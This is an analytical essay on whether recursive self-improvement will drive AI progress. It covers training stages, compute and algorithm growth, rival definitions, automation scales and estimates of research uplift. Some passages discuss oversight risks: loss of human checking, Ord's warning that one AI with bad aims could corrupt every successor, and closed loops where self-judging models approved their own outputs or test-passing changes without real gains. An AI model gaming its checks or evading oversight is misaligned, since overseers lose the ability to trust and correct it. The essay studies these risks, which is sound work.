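# Recursive self-improvement as the main driver of AI progress

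## How AI models are built, and the claim about who will drive progress

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Some writers reserve the term for the extreme case, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human work. The broader sense covers any degree of AI involvement, including the current one, in which people and models share the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers already hand a growing part of their research and engineering to their own models. If that continues, work done by AI systems could become the main cause of further AI progress, ahead of the increases in researchers, money and chips that have driven it so far. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what building a model involves.

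### From raw text to a finished model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and their developers keep many of the details private. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a mid-sized reasoning model, gives more detail than most, and the stages it describes are broadly the ones other developers use.

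To build MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's team first gathered web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code, extracted the text, and removed low-quality pages, AI-generated text and duplicates. Duplicates are harmful because a model trained on the same passage many times tends to memorise it instead of learning anything general. The model then went through pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across the whole collection. This stage used 30 trillion tokens and about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A pretrained model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving, and it is poor at long tasks.

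Many developers now add a mid-training stage at this point, using more science, mathematics and code, and longer documents. Whether the later stages work at all can depend on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced large reasoning gains on Qwen, a Chinese model family, and failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training. In its account, Qwen's base model already sometimes checked and corrected itself, and the later training could strengthen this behavior.

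Reinforcement learning is the core of post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The model attempts problems and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Microsoft trained three specialist models this way, for scientific reasoning, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them into one model. Throughout post-training, developers also evaluate the model and do red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

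Evaluating models also involves choosing what counts as better. During pretraining, Microsoft's team ranked candidate designs by a weighted average of nearly 40 internal tests. People set the weights, giving half to coding, 17.5% each to mathematics and other sciences, and the rest to general knowledge and languages other than English. A system that improved models by this measure would mostly improve their coding.

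### The experiments behind the final run

Testing every design choice on a full-sized model would be too expensive, so developers try ideas on small models first. However, an idea that helps a small model often helps a large one less. Microsoft AI therefore trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size for each proposed change and checks whether the benefit persists as the models get larger. An accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next round.

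The team measures the benefit as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the old recipe would need to match the new result divided by the compute the new recipe used. A gain of 1.3 means that the old recipe would need 30% more. One alternative arrangement of the network's layers scored 1.03 when the team counted arithmetic operations, a slight improvement, but 0.82 when it counted training time on Microsoft's own machines, a clear loss. The team kept the old arrangement. An idea that is good in principle can therefore fail in practice because the existing engineering doesn't run it efficiently.

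All this takes two kinds of labour. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, matches them to two common job titles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by training stage but decided against it, partly because some of them, such as writing code for experiments, recur at every stage.

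AI progress depends rather little on inspiration, according to *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic's in-house institute. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), likewise attributes most gains in efficiency to many small changes that add up. Small changes with a measurable result are the easiest kind of research to automate. Anthropic, which sells AI systems that can do such work, concedes in its essay that choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that ability.

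### Compute, data and better algorithms

Models improve from one generation to the next because developers use more compute (computing power), use more data, or find better algorithms, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute and data. These categories overlap. For example, cleaning an old web crawl more carefully adds no data, but it lowers the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, so it appears in the statistics as a better algorithm.

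The usual measure of algorithms is algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a company needs 200 units of compute to train a model that reaches a certain test score. Its researchers use 900 units on trial runs and find a better recipe that reaches the same score with a final run of 100 units, which doubles algorithmic efficiency. The 900 units are experimental compute, the computing power used for research experiments and not for the final training run or for serving users. The experiments used more compute than they saved on this one model, but they can still be worthwhile because every later and larger run can use the better recipe too.

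The proportions in this example are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other runs that never fed directly into a released model, and 10% to final training runs.

Genewein and colleagues give round numbers for yearly growth over the past decade. With better hardware, the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. Multiplying these gives roughly 11 times more "effective compute" each year, which they round down to 10.

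The figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates in their survey range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to 10-fold a year for the whole training process. They also note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so the contributions of ideas and hardware can't be cleanly separated.

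### From Good's explosion to the laboratories' plans

I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist, described how machines might take over this work in a 1965 passage that Ord (2026) quotes at length in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord notes that the argument assumes this process repeats, with each system building a successor that is a better designer than itself.

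In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the process in equations, and Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil followed with their own equations around the turn of the century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2001 when he extended Good's argument. Cunningham and colleagues say he popularised the term and plausibly coined it.

For the next two decades this was a subject for theorists. It became a company target in October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. Its "research intern" follows people's instructions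 on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The planned successor could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, according to Fortune (2026). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects the systems of the next few years "to increasingly drive their own development" and calls for extreme caution.

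Not every laboratory researcher shares the goal. Weston and Foerster of Meta argued in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) for building systems that are good at doing research with people, which they consider both safer and easier to achieve than self-improvement. Observers also disagree about the significance of AI's current use in research. Toner and colleagues report that some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the arrival of spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which also made work faster but did not lead to an intelligence explosion.

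### The gap in Good's inference

A machine that meets Good's definition beats people at every intellectual task, so it can design a better machine than people can. But the definition doesn't guarantee the explosion he inferred from it, because an explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming without shrinking.

If the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but the series never gets more than about 21% beyond its starting point. If each machine instead adds 10% and takes the same time to do so, capability grows at a steady percentage rate. That rate rises only if the percentage gains grow from one generation to the next or arrive at shorter intervals.

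There is some reason to expect shrinking gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, because the easier discoveries come early. Unlike those industries, AI research makes a product that can do the research itself. A better model may be a better researcher, or a cheaper one that a company can run in more copies. Whether the extra effort outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems depends on how large each is, which can't be determined from Good's definition.

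Good also left out everything a designer needs besides intelligence. If a brilliant machine has to wait for chips, data or the result of a three-month training run, that wait will limit how fast it can improve its successor.

### The claim in four premises

With those gaps filled in, the claim that recursive self-improvement will become the main source of AI progress rests on four premises:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research.
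2. Their results make the next AI systems better researchers.
3. This feedback adds more to progress than growth in outside inputs, such as people, chips and money, does.
4. No other scarce input holds the feedback back.

Each can fail while the others hold. AI systems might do nearly all the research but focus on making chatbots cheaper to serve, which would do little to make their successors better researchers. Each generation might be better at research than the last and still add less to progress than the next round of data centres. Or the feedback might be strong for a year and then stall because human reviewers cannot keep up. OpenAI similarly says that in current research, capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and a failure at any step can constrain the whole loop.

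The premise about who does the work is different from the premise about what adds most to progress, though the two are easy to confuse. The main contributor is whoever does most of the research work, by some stated measure such as hours or tasks. The main driver is the cause that accounts for more than half of the rate of progress, by some stated method of attribution. In the full automation scenario in Anthropic's essay, AI systems build their successors and people mostly check the results. AI is the main contributor there, but Anthropic expects the pace to depend on how much compute is available, or on how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. If compute sets the pace, the main driver could be the supply of chips.

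At one of the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give, AI systems could do all the work on algorithms and still not be the main driver of progress. Growth factors multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that method, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 45% of the growth in effective compute, and hardware and spending account for the rest. At six times a year, a higher estimate that the same report cites for modern models, the share from algorithms rises to about 58%, so AI systems that did all the work on algorithms would be the main driver. Both percentages are high estimates of AI's contribution, because they include whatever algorithmic progress human researchers would have made without it. AI systems could also do a small fraction of the work and still account for most of the pace, if they did the one step that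 had been holding up everything else.

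## Whether people must be out of the loop for improvement to count as recursive

None of the four premises requires AI research to proceed without people, but several prominent definitions of recursive self-improvement do. The difference caused confusion in the UK on November 30, 2026. *Technical primer*, published that day by the government's AI Security Institute, explains how AI helps to build AI. It uses the term for AI research that needs no human intervention, and adds that people currently still set research priorities and judge the results. On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the institute when he said that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026). On the institute's definition, the process hasn't begun, so it can't have sped up. Burnham presumably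 meant the growing use of AI in AI research, which the institute calls AI R&D automation.

### Definitions that require full automation

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic's in-house institute uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. The phrase "erupted on social media" after that essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). Scribner's Axios explainer, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), similarly defines the term as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance".

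Read literally, these definitions are about what AI can do without people, so the strict sense requires that people be unnecessary but still allows them to take part. A company whose AI didn't need researchers could keep them on its projects anyway, out of caution or because a law required it.

Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), applies a stricter standard. In Yang's view, a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. Yang gives two reasons why current systems fall short. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and developers must check AI-written code line by line because too much of it doesn't work. The first reason still holds, but the second is weaker. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, judge that its model Claude now writes code about as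 well as the company's engineers do, and an automated reviewer reads every proposed change.

### Definitions that leave people in

Ord uses the term "very inclusively". He counts cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and everything in between. He also counts an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, whether the gains explode, merely multiply the speed of progress, or quickly fizzle out. This breadth suits his purpose of working out how fast such feedback could go, because feedback can exist at any degree of automation.

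Genewein and colleagues use the word "self" only to describe the structure of the process, in which AI helps with the research that produces AI. They add that "recursive auto-improvement" would be an equally good name. They say weak versions that involve people are arguably already running, and give automated search for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design as examples.

They also argue that AI systems can improve without better code or chips. One system can leave behind useful data, such as proofs, software tools or worked solutions, for the next to learn from. Groups of agents can also specialise, which frees resources for more agents and more specialisation. Over recent history, people became more capable mostly in these two ways, through culture and the division of labour, and hardly at all through genetic changes. A definition that covered only an AI rewriting its own program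 would exclude both.

The obvious objection to the broad sense is that it covers too much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the term means a technology contributing to its own improvement, it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Smiths used iron hammers to make better hammers, and engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses this by requiring that the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity for further improvement. A growing share of AI work doesn't by itself show that they do. The same paper reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the case where AI does much of the work with limited human direction. Even that case can still depend on human infrastructure, as long as whoever makes the claim specifies how much people do, and where.

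Cunningham and colleagues think the term is too muddled to keep, so they replace it with four others. The table paraphrases their definitions and adds what each implies about the role of people.

| Term | Meaning | What it implies about people |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. | They may do nearly all the work. |
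| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. | They are replaceable, but slow adoption or regulation may keep them in their jobs. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep progress speeding up while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. | A constant number of them may still take part. |
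| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. | Nothing. |

None of the four requires people to be out of the loop. The last is a mathematical idealisation, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. People who work with such models generally assume that some limit would be reached first.

### Schemes with degrees

Several groups have proposed scales for the degree of automation. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them partly by "loop closure", which they define by who checks an improvement before it takes effect. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic test or a scoring model approves the changes, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its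 own changes with no human review.

Nearly all of the surveyed work belongs in the middle category, and some of it moved there from full closure. In earlier experiments, models criticised and revised their own answers with no outside check, which often failed to improve answers to reasoning problems or made them worse. Most newer systems rely on an external signal, such as whether a program runs correctly. Chen, Wang and Qu describe the change as a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability. Their counts are approximate because they classified papers largely by keywords, and they could see only the work that frontier laboratories had published.

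A scale from China measures who makes the decisions. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, has five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises:

- At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
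- At Levels 3 and 4, it also takes over decisions about what to learn next and how to adapt after deployment.
- At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself.

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes that development remains largely human-led at the lower levels. Even at Level 5, the highest, the scheme allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases.

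The 35 researchers classified 491 existing papers and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at Level 5, the highest. The levels describe how much control a system has over its own improvement, and a system with the power to redesign its improvement process may not make that process any better. Sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

Other scales are based on whether the means of improvement gets better, regardless of human involvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2015 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level is self-modification without improvement, as in a computer virus that keeps rewriting its code. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. The highest level, strong recursive self-improvement, raises the ability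 to improve. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent that uses its experience to update its model or its tools counts as "self-evolving", but the improvement is recursive only if the agent also revises the procedure that makes the updates.

This last criterion works well for small agents, whose updating procedure is a separate piece of code that one can inspect. It fits a large laboratory less well, because the model produced by one round of research helps carry out the next. A model that is better at research therefore improves the procedure, even if nobody has edited the procedure's code.

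### Five hard cases

A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile themselves. Suppose a programmer adds an optimisation that makes all compiled programs 10% faster. Once the compiler has compiled itself with that optimisation, it runs 10% faster too. Compiling it again produces exactly the same program, because making the compiler faster doesn't change the instructions it generates.

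No person has to act during these rounds, so the loop is closed, but it yields nothing after the initial gain. Any further improvement needs a programmer's idea. The compiler fails the strict definition because it doesn't design anything, and it fails Ord's because it isn't AI. It qualifies only under the very loose usage that Cunningham and colleagues reject.

An agent can often edit its "harness", the instructions, tools, memory and control code around its weights, while the weights themselves (the parameters set in training) stay fixed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) proposes four criteria for this kind of self-design: a system open to inspection, a component that modifies it, feedback that selects among the modifications, and repetition. None of these requires new weights. The paper's most direct example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code.

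*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports a careful test of a simple agent of this type. A language model with frozen weights controlled a simulated robot and could change only the text it reads. After each of five separate improvement runs, the agent passed between 18 and 42 more of 99 held-out test episodes than it had with the original text. Much of what it learned was how to use a fixed number of requests sparingly. It was much less clear whether the agent had also become better at improving itself. It adopted one change to its improvement method, and the benefit was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

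The agent improved and kept its improvements, but the experiment didn't show that they led to further ones. An agent with fixed weights could in principle still meet the broad definition, if better tools helped it find still better tools, although the frozen model's abilities probably limit how far this can go.

When a model trains a successor that shares none of its code or weights, it is hard to say what the "self" is. Ord explicitly includes this case, and the structural reading of Genewein and colleagues also covers it. The strict definition, too, refers to a successor, which needn't be a modified copy. Excluding the case would be odd, because a full pretraining run generally starts from random weights, and even a fully automated laboratory would often produce successors of this kind.

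Whether improvement counts as recursive depends more on what the new model does next than on what built it. The loop continues if the new model takes over the research. When a model trains an excellent weather-forecasting model, AI has built better AI, but the process ends there because the forecasting model won't build anything.

The definitions disagree most sharply about a laboratory where people only choose the problems. Ord would include it, but Yang and Anthropic would exclude it. Anthropic's essay has a separate scenario for AI development that is largely automated while people set research directions and judge the results. Anthropic has already tried a small version of such a laboratory, in which people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules, and a group of agents designed all the experiments.

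If people in such a laboratory only choose the problems, how much human work remains depends on what choosing involves. It could mean picking one of ten proposals that the AI has written, tested and ranked, which takes a few minutes. It could also mean recognising that the whole line of research is a dead end, which may be the hardest thing anyone in the laboratory does.

If a person only approves a laboratory's annual budget and AI systems do everything else, the research needs no human work and the strict definition applies. The person could still stop everything by refusing to sign, but every fully automated laboratory would depend on people in this way, including those who make its chips and run its power stations. The strict definition is therefore usable only if it covers the work of research and development and leaves out the supply of resources.

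Approving budgets can also amount to directing research. A manager who reads each project's results before deciding whether to fund the next stage is choosing which problems to pursue and which results to trust, so a laboratory with such a manager belongs with the previous case.

### The case for the strict sense

The main argument for reserving the term for improvement without people is that removing the last bit of human work has a much larger effect than removing the same amount earlier. Suppose one round of research takes 100 hours of human work, and AI takes over all but the five hours people spend choosing the experiment and judging the result. Even if the AI's part took no time, the same staff could complete at most 20 times as many rounds. If AI then takes over the last five hours, human labour no longer limits the number of rounds, and the pace depends on computing power and other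 inputs.

The second argument concerns oversight. As long as a project cannot continue until a person has read the results, somebody sees what the AI systems are doing, even if that person isn't thinking about safety. Once the project can continue without that person, checking becomes extra work that a company in a race has a reason to skip. Mistakes could also last longer. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement might allow a single AI with bad aims to corrupt every system that comes after it. This is easiest if nobody outside the chain of AI systems examines what each system passes to the next.

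A strict definition also reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for something that hasn't happened. If the term already covers an engineer using a coding assistant, people will need a new one for a laboratory that runs without them, and they may not notice when laboratories start to do so.

### The case for the broad sense

The best reason for using the term broadly is that a large acceleration could come well before full automation. In the 100-hour example, research could go nearly 20 times faster while people still made all the important choices. In its scenario for this intermediate stage, Anthropic expects that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with people still setting directions.

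Some of the dangers depend only on speed. The AI Security Institute warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure what new models can do, assess their risks, and develop and test safeguards. That could happen even in a laboratory with many people, if they were all too busy to look closely. A government that waited for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense might respond after the fastest period of progress had begun.

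The strict sense is also hard to test, because the only sure way to find out whether people are needed is to remove them. A laboratory could reach the point where it no longer needed them without anyone noticing, because its staff would still be approving plans that would have worked just as well without approval. Outsiders can more easily observe how fast models improve or how many hours people spend on each round of research.

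AI development already meets the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, or very nearly does. Saying that recursive self-improvement is happening in this sense is therefore informative only with a figure for the size of the effect, since the speed-up could be 2% or 2,000%.

The broad sense, which allows people in the loop, is on balance the right one for working out what drives AI progress. The feedback can work with people involved, and it can account for more than half of the rate of progress without being the only cause. The strict sense marks a real but blurry boundary when the question is who could still notice a problem and stop the process.

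### Participation, closure and gain

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three quantities as one. Participation is the share of research work that AI systems do, measured in hours or tasks. Closure is how much of the cycle from one model to the next runs without human work. Gain is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes after one pass through the loop.

In a completely closed loop, AI does all the work, so participation is also total. Short of that, participation and closure can differ widely. AI systems might do 99% of the hours of work in a laboratory where every round has to wait two weeks for a committee. Participation would be almost total, but the loop could not complete even one round without people.

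Whether people are in the loop does not determine the gain. In a laboratory where people choose every project, a 10% improvement in its models might let the same staff find a further improvement of 12%, which leads to one of 14.4%, and so on. If each round takes the same time, progress accelerates, even with people involved at every step. A fully automated laboratory whose improvements halve each round, as in the earlier example of Good's machines, is recursive by the strict definition but soon makes almost no progress. When outside inputs stay constant, the outcome depends on whether the gain is above one.

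Closed loops have failed to produce improvement in real experiments. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model judged its own answers during training and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. The paper also cites a robotics study in which the system kept approving changes to a robot's skills that passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was supposed to learn.

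Some researchers already treat these quantities separately. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) classifies methods once by what improves and again by who drives the improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and similar systems, grades the evidence that a system has become better at improving and records human involvement separately. A robot that engineers supervise closely can therefore reach the top grade, which full autonomy does not guarantee.

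However, evidence of gain is scarce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, including 90 whose authors describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of these 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select the changes, which is a reasonable way to show that the system got better. But a better final system may result from a long search by a method that never improved. Only 22% repeated the whole improvement process and checked the results at least twice, so many of the reported gains could be due to one lucky run.

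Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test to find out whether the improver has improved. Researchers give the earlier and later versions of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors that each produces. Without a common starting system, the later version may look better only because it had a better system to work on, or worse because the easy improvements were already gone. Among the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver and 23 of those reported some related comparison, but only four compared the versions on equal terms.

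The swap test can be used even when people are involved in the research. A company could give two matched groups of researchers the same starting model and computing budget, have one group use last year's AI system and the other this year's, and see which builds the better successor. With enough repetitions, the difference would show how much the newer system adds to research, even if people chose every experiment.

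## How much of AI research AI systems do

Premise 1 is that AI systems come to do most AI research work. At Anthropic they already write most of the code, but people still choose most of what the company works on. Whether AI systems already do most of the work there depends on what counts as research work.

### Four measures of contribution

The share of code that AI systems write is the easiest measure to count. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's useful output, is closer to what matters but much harder to measure. Two other measures are the share of research spending that pays for AI work and the share of decisions that AI systems make about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to stop.

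These measures can produce very different results for the same project. Suppose a project used to take a researcher 40 hours, 20 of them writing code and 20 planning, reading and interpreting results. An AI system now writes 95% of the code, and the researcher's coding time falls to 2 hours. The project now takes 22 hours, an uplift of 1.8. If the researcher costs $100 an hour and the AI system costs $200 for the whole project, AI accounts for 8% of the total cost. AI's share of the decisions about direction is zero, because the researcher still makes all of them.

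An uplift of two is a natural halfway mark, because the same people would produce half as much without the tools. Unlike with ordinary shares, though, people and AI can each be responsible for more than half of the output, because it would fall to zero without the people.

Spending is the measure with the least public data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies and governments could track, including the "capital share", the percentage of all AI research and development spending that goes to compute. A rising capital share could be a sign of automation. But a laboratory that trains large models spends heavily on chips even if people design every experiment, so a high capital share on its own shows little about who does the research. Comparing staff pay with the cost of running models for the company's own researchers would be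 more informative. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how they divide compute among research activities, which would supply half of that comparison.

AI's share of research spending would probably understate its share of the work, because AI work costs less per hour. In a safety project that Anthropic's agents ran themselves, 800 hours of agent work used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. Experienced programmers can cost $150 an hour. At those prices, AI systems could work 80% of the hours and account for less than 40% of the total cost.

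### The code at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code itself. The 80% covers only production code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, which is arguably the better count for research, since a lot of research code is written for one experiment and never goes into a product. Linford (2026), in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*, links to a November report that Anthropic now puts Claude's share of new code above 90%. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company that puts AI's share of new code at 50%, so Google is either further behind or counts differently.

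Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents arrived. The essay gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, but the difference matters fairly little because output per person was flat until 2025.

Together, the two figures suggest that 80% is too low. If engineers merge eight units of code where they used to merge one, and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 1.6 units are more than the engineers used to write without help. They are unlikely to be typing more code now than they did then, and one employee reported not having written any for about five months. Anthropic says that its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files that ordinary programs generate automatically, which probably explains the discrepancy.

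Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The company had never thought the problem worth four years of an engineer's time, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than that.

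### What researchers estimate, and what trials found

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model. It asked how much they produced with the model compared with what they would produce without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Restricting the question to those projects is useful because it should exclude most of the work that people take on only because AI has made it easier.

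An earlier Anthropic poll, with results from November 2025 for the older model Claude Opus 4.5, gave a lower median of two and a mean above three, according to a summary quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. Those respondents were heavy users, so the two polls are not strictly comparable. Hjalmar Wijk, who wrote the summary, suspected that people were overestimating their gains, and Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below four.

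People overestimate AI's contribution to research partly because they confuse speed with value. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked about the two separately in a May 2026 survey. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how much more the respondents, their teams or their managers get of what they care about. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but may have needed only two.

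METR had also shown that people can misjudge even how much AI speeds them up. In a trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown doesn't describe current tools. The developers' misjudgment is still a reason to doubt self-estimates, although Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with AI than those developers had.

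METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low.

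By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which paid $50 an hour, compared with $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection can hide almost the whole effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours each to 2. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 42, or by nearly half. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

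METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task: making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without AI, so this measures the newer model's gain over the older one, not the full uplift from AI. The gain is large for models only months apart, but the task has a clear numerical score, and AI is best at that kind of work.

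### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

Because good trials are so hard to run, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to estimate the uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold increase in code there. Kwa defines uplift as the factor by which all researchers would have to speed up, in everything they do, to match the benefit of the AI tools.

The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

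research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If AI helps only with coding, "everything else" stays constant, and the uplift is 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8.

The formula above assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, which may not hold. For example, extra code might be nearly useless without extra thinking. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation for different degrees of substitutability, meaning how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. The formula corresponds to a value of 1. At lower values, extra work of one kind is less useful without more of the other.

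| Substitutability | Coding speed-up per hour needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with how easily code can substitute for other research work. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will move their time out of coding, and they can then produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers will move into coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The estimates are close partly because the multiple happens to be eight, and Kwa shows that they would depend more on substitutability at other multiples. If substitutability were zero, meaning that research needs code and other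 work in fixed proportions, code output could never have more than doubled, so the eightfold increase rules that case out.

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up throwaway scripts much more than code that an expensive experiment depends on. In that case, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

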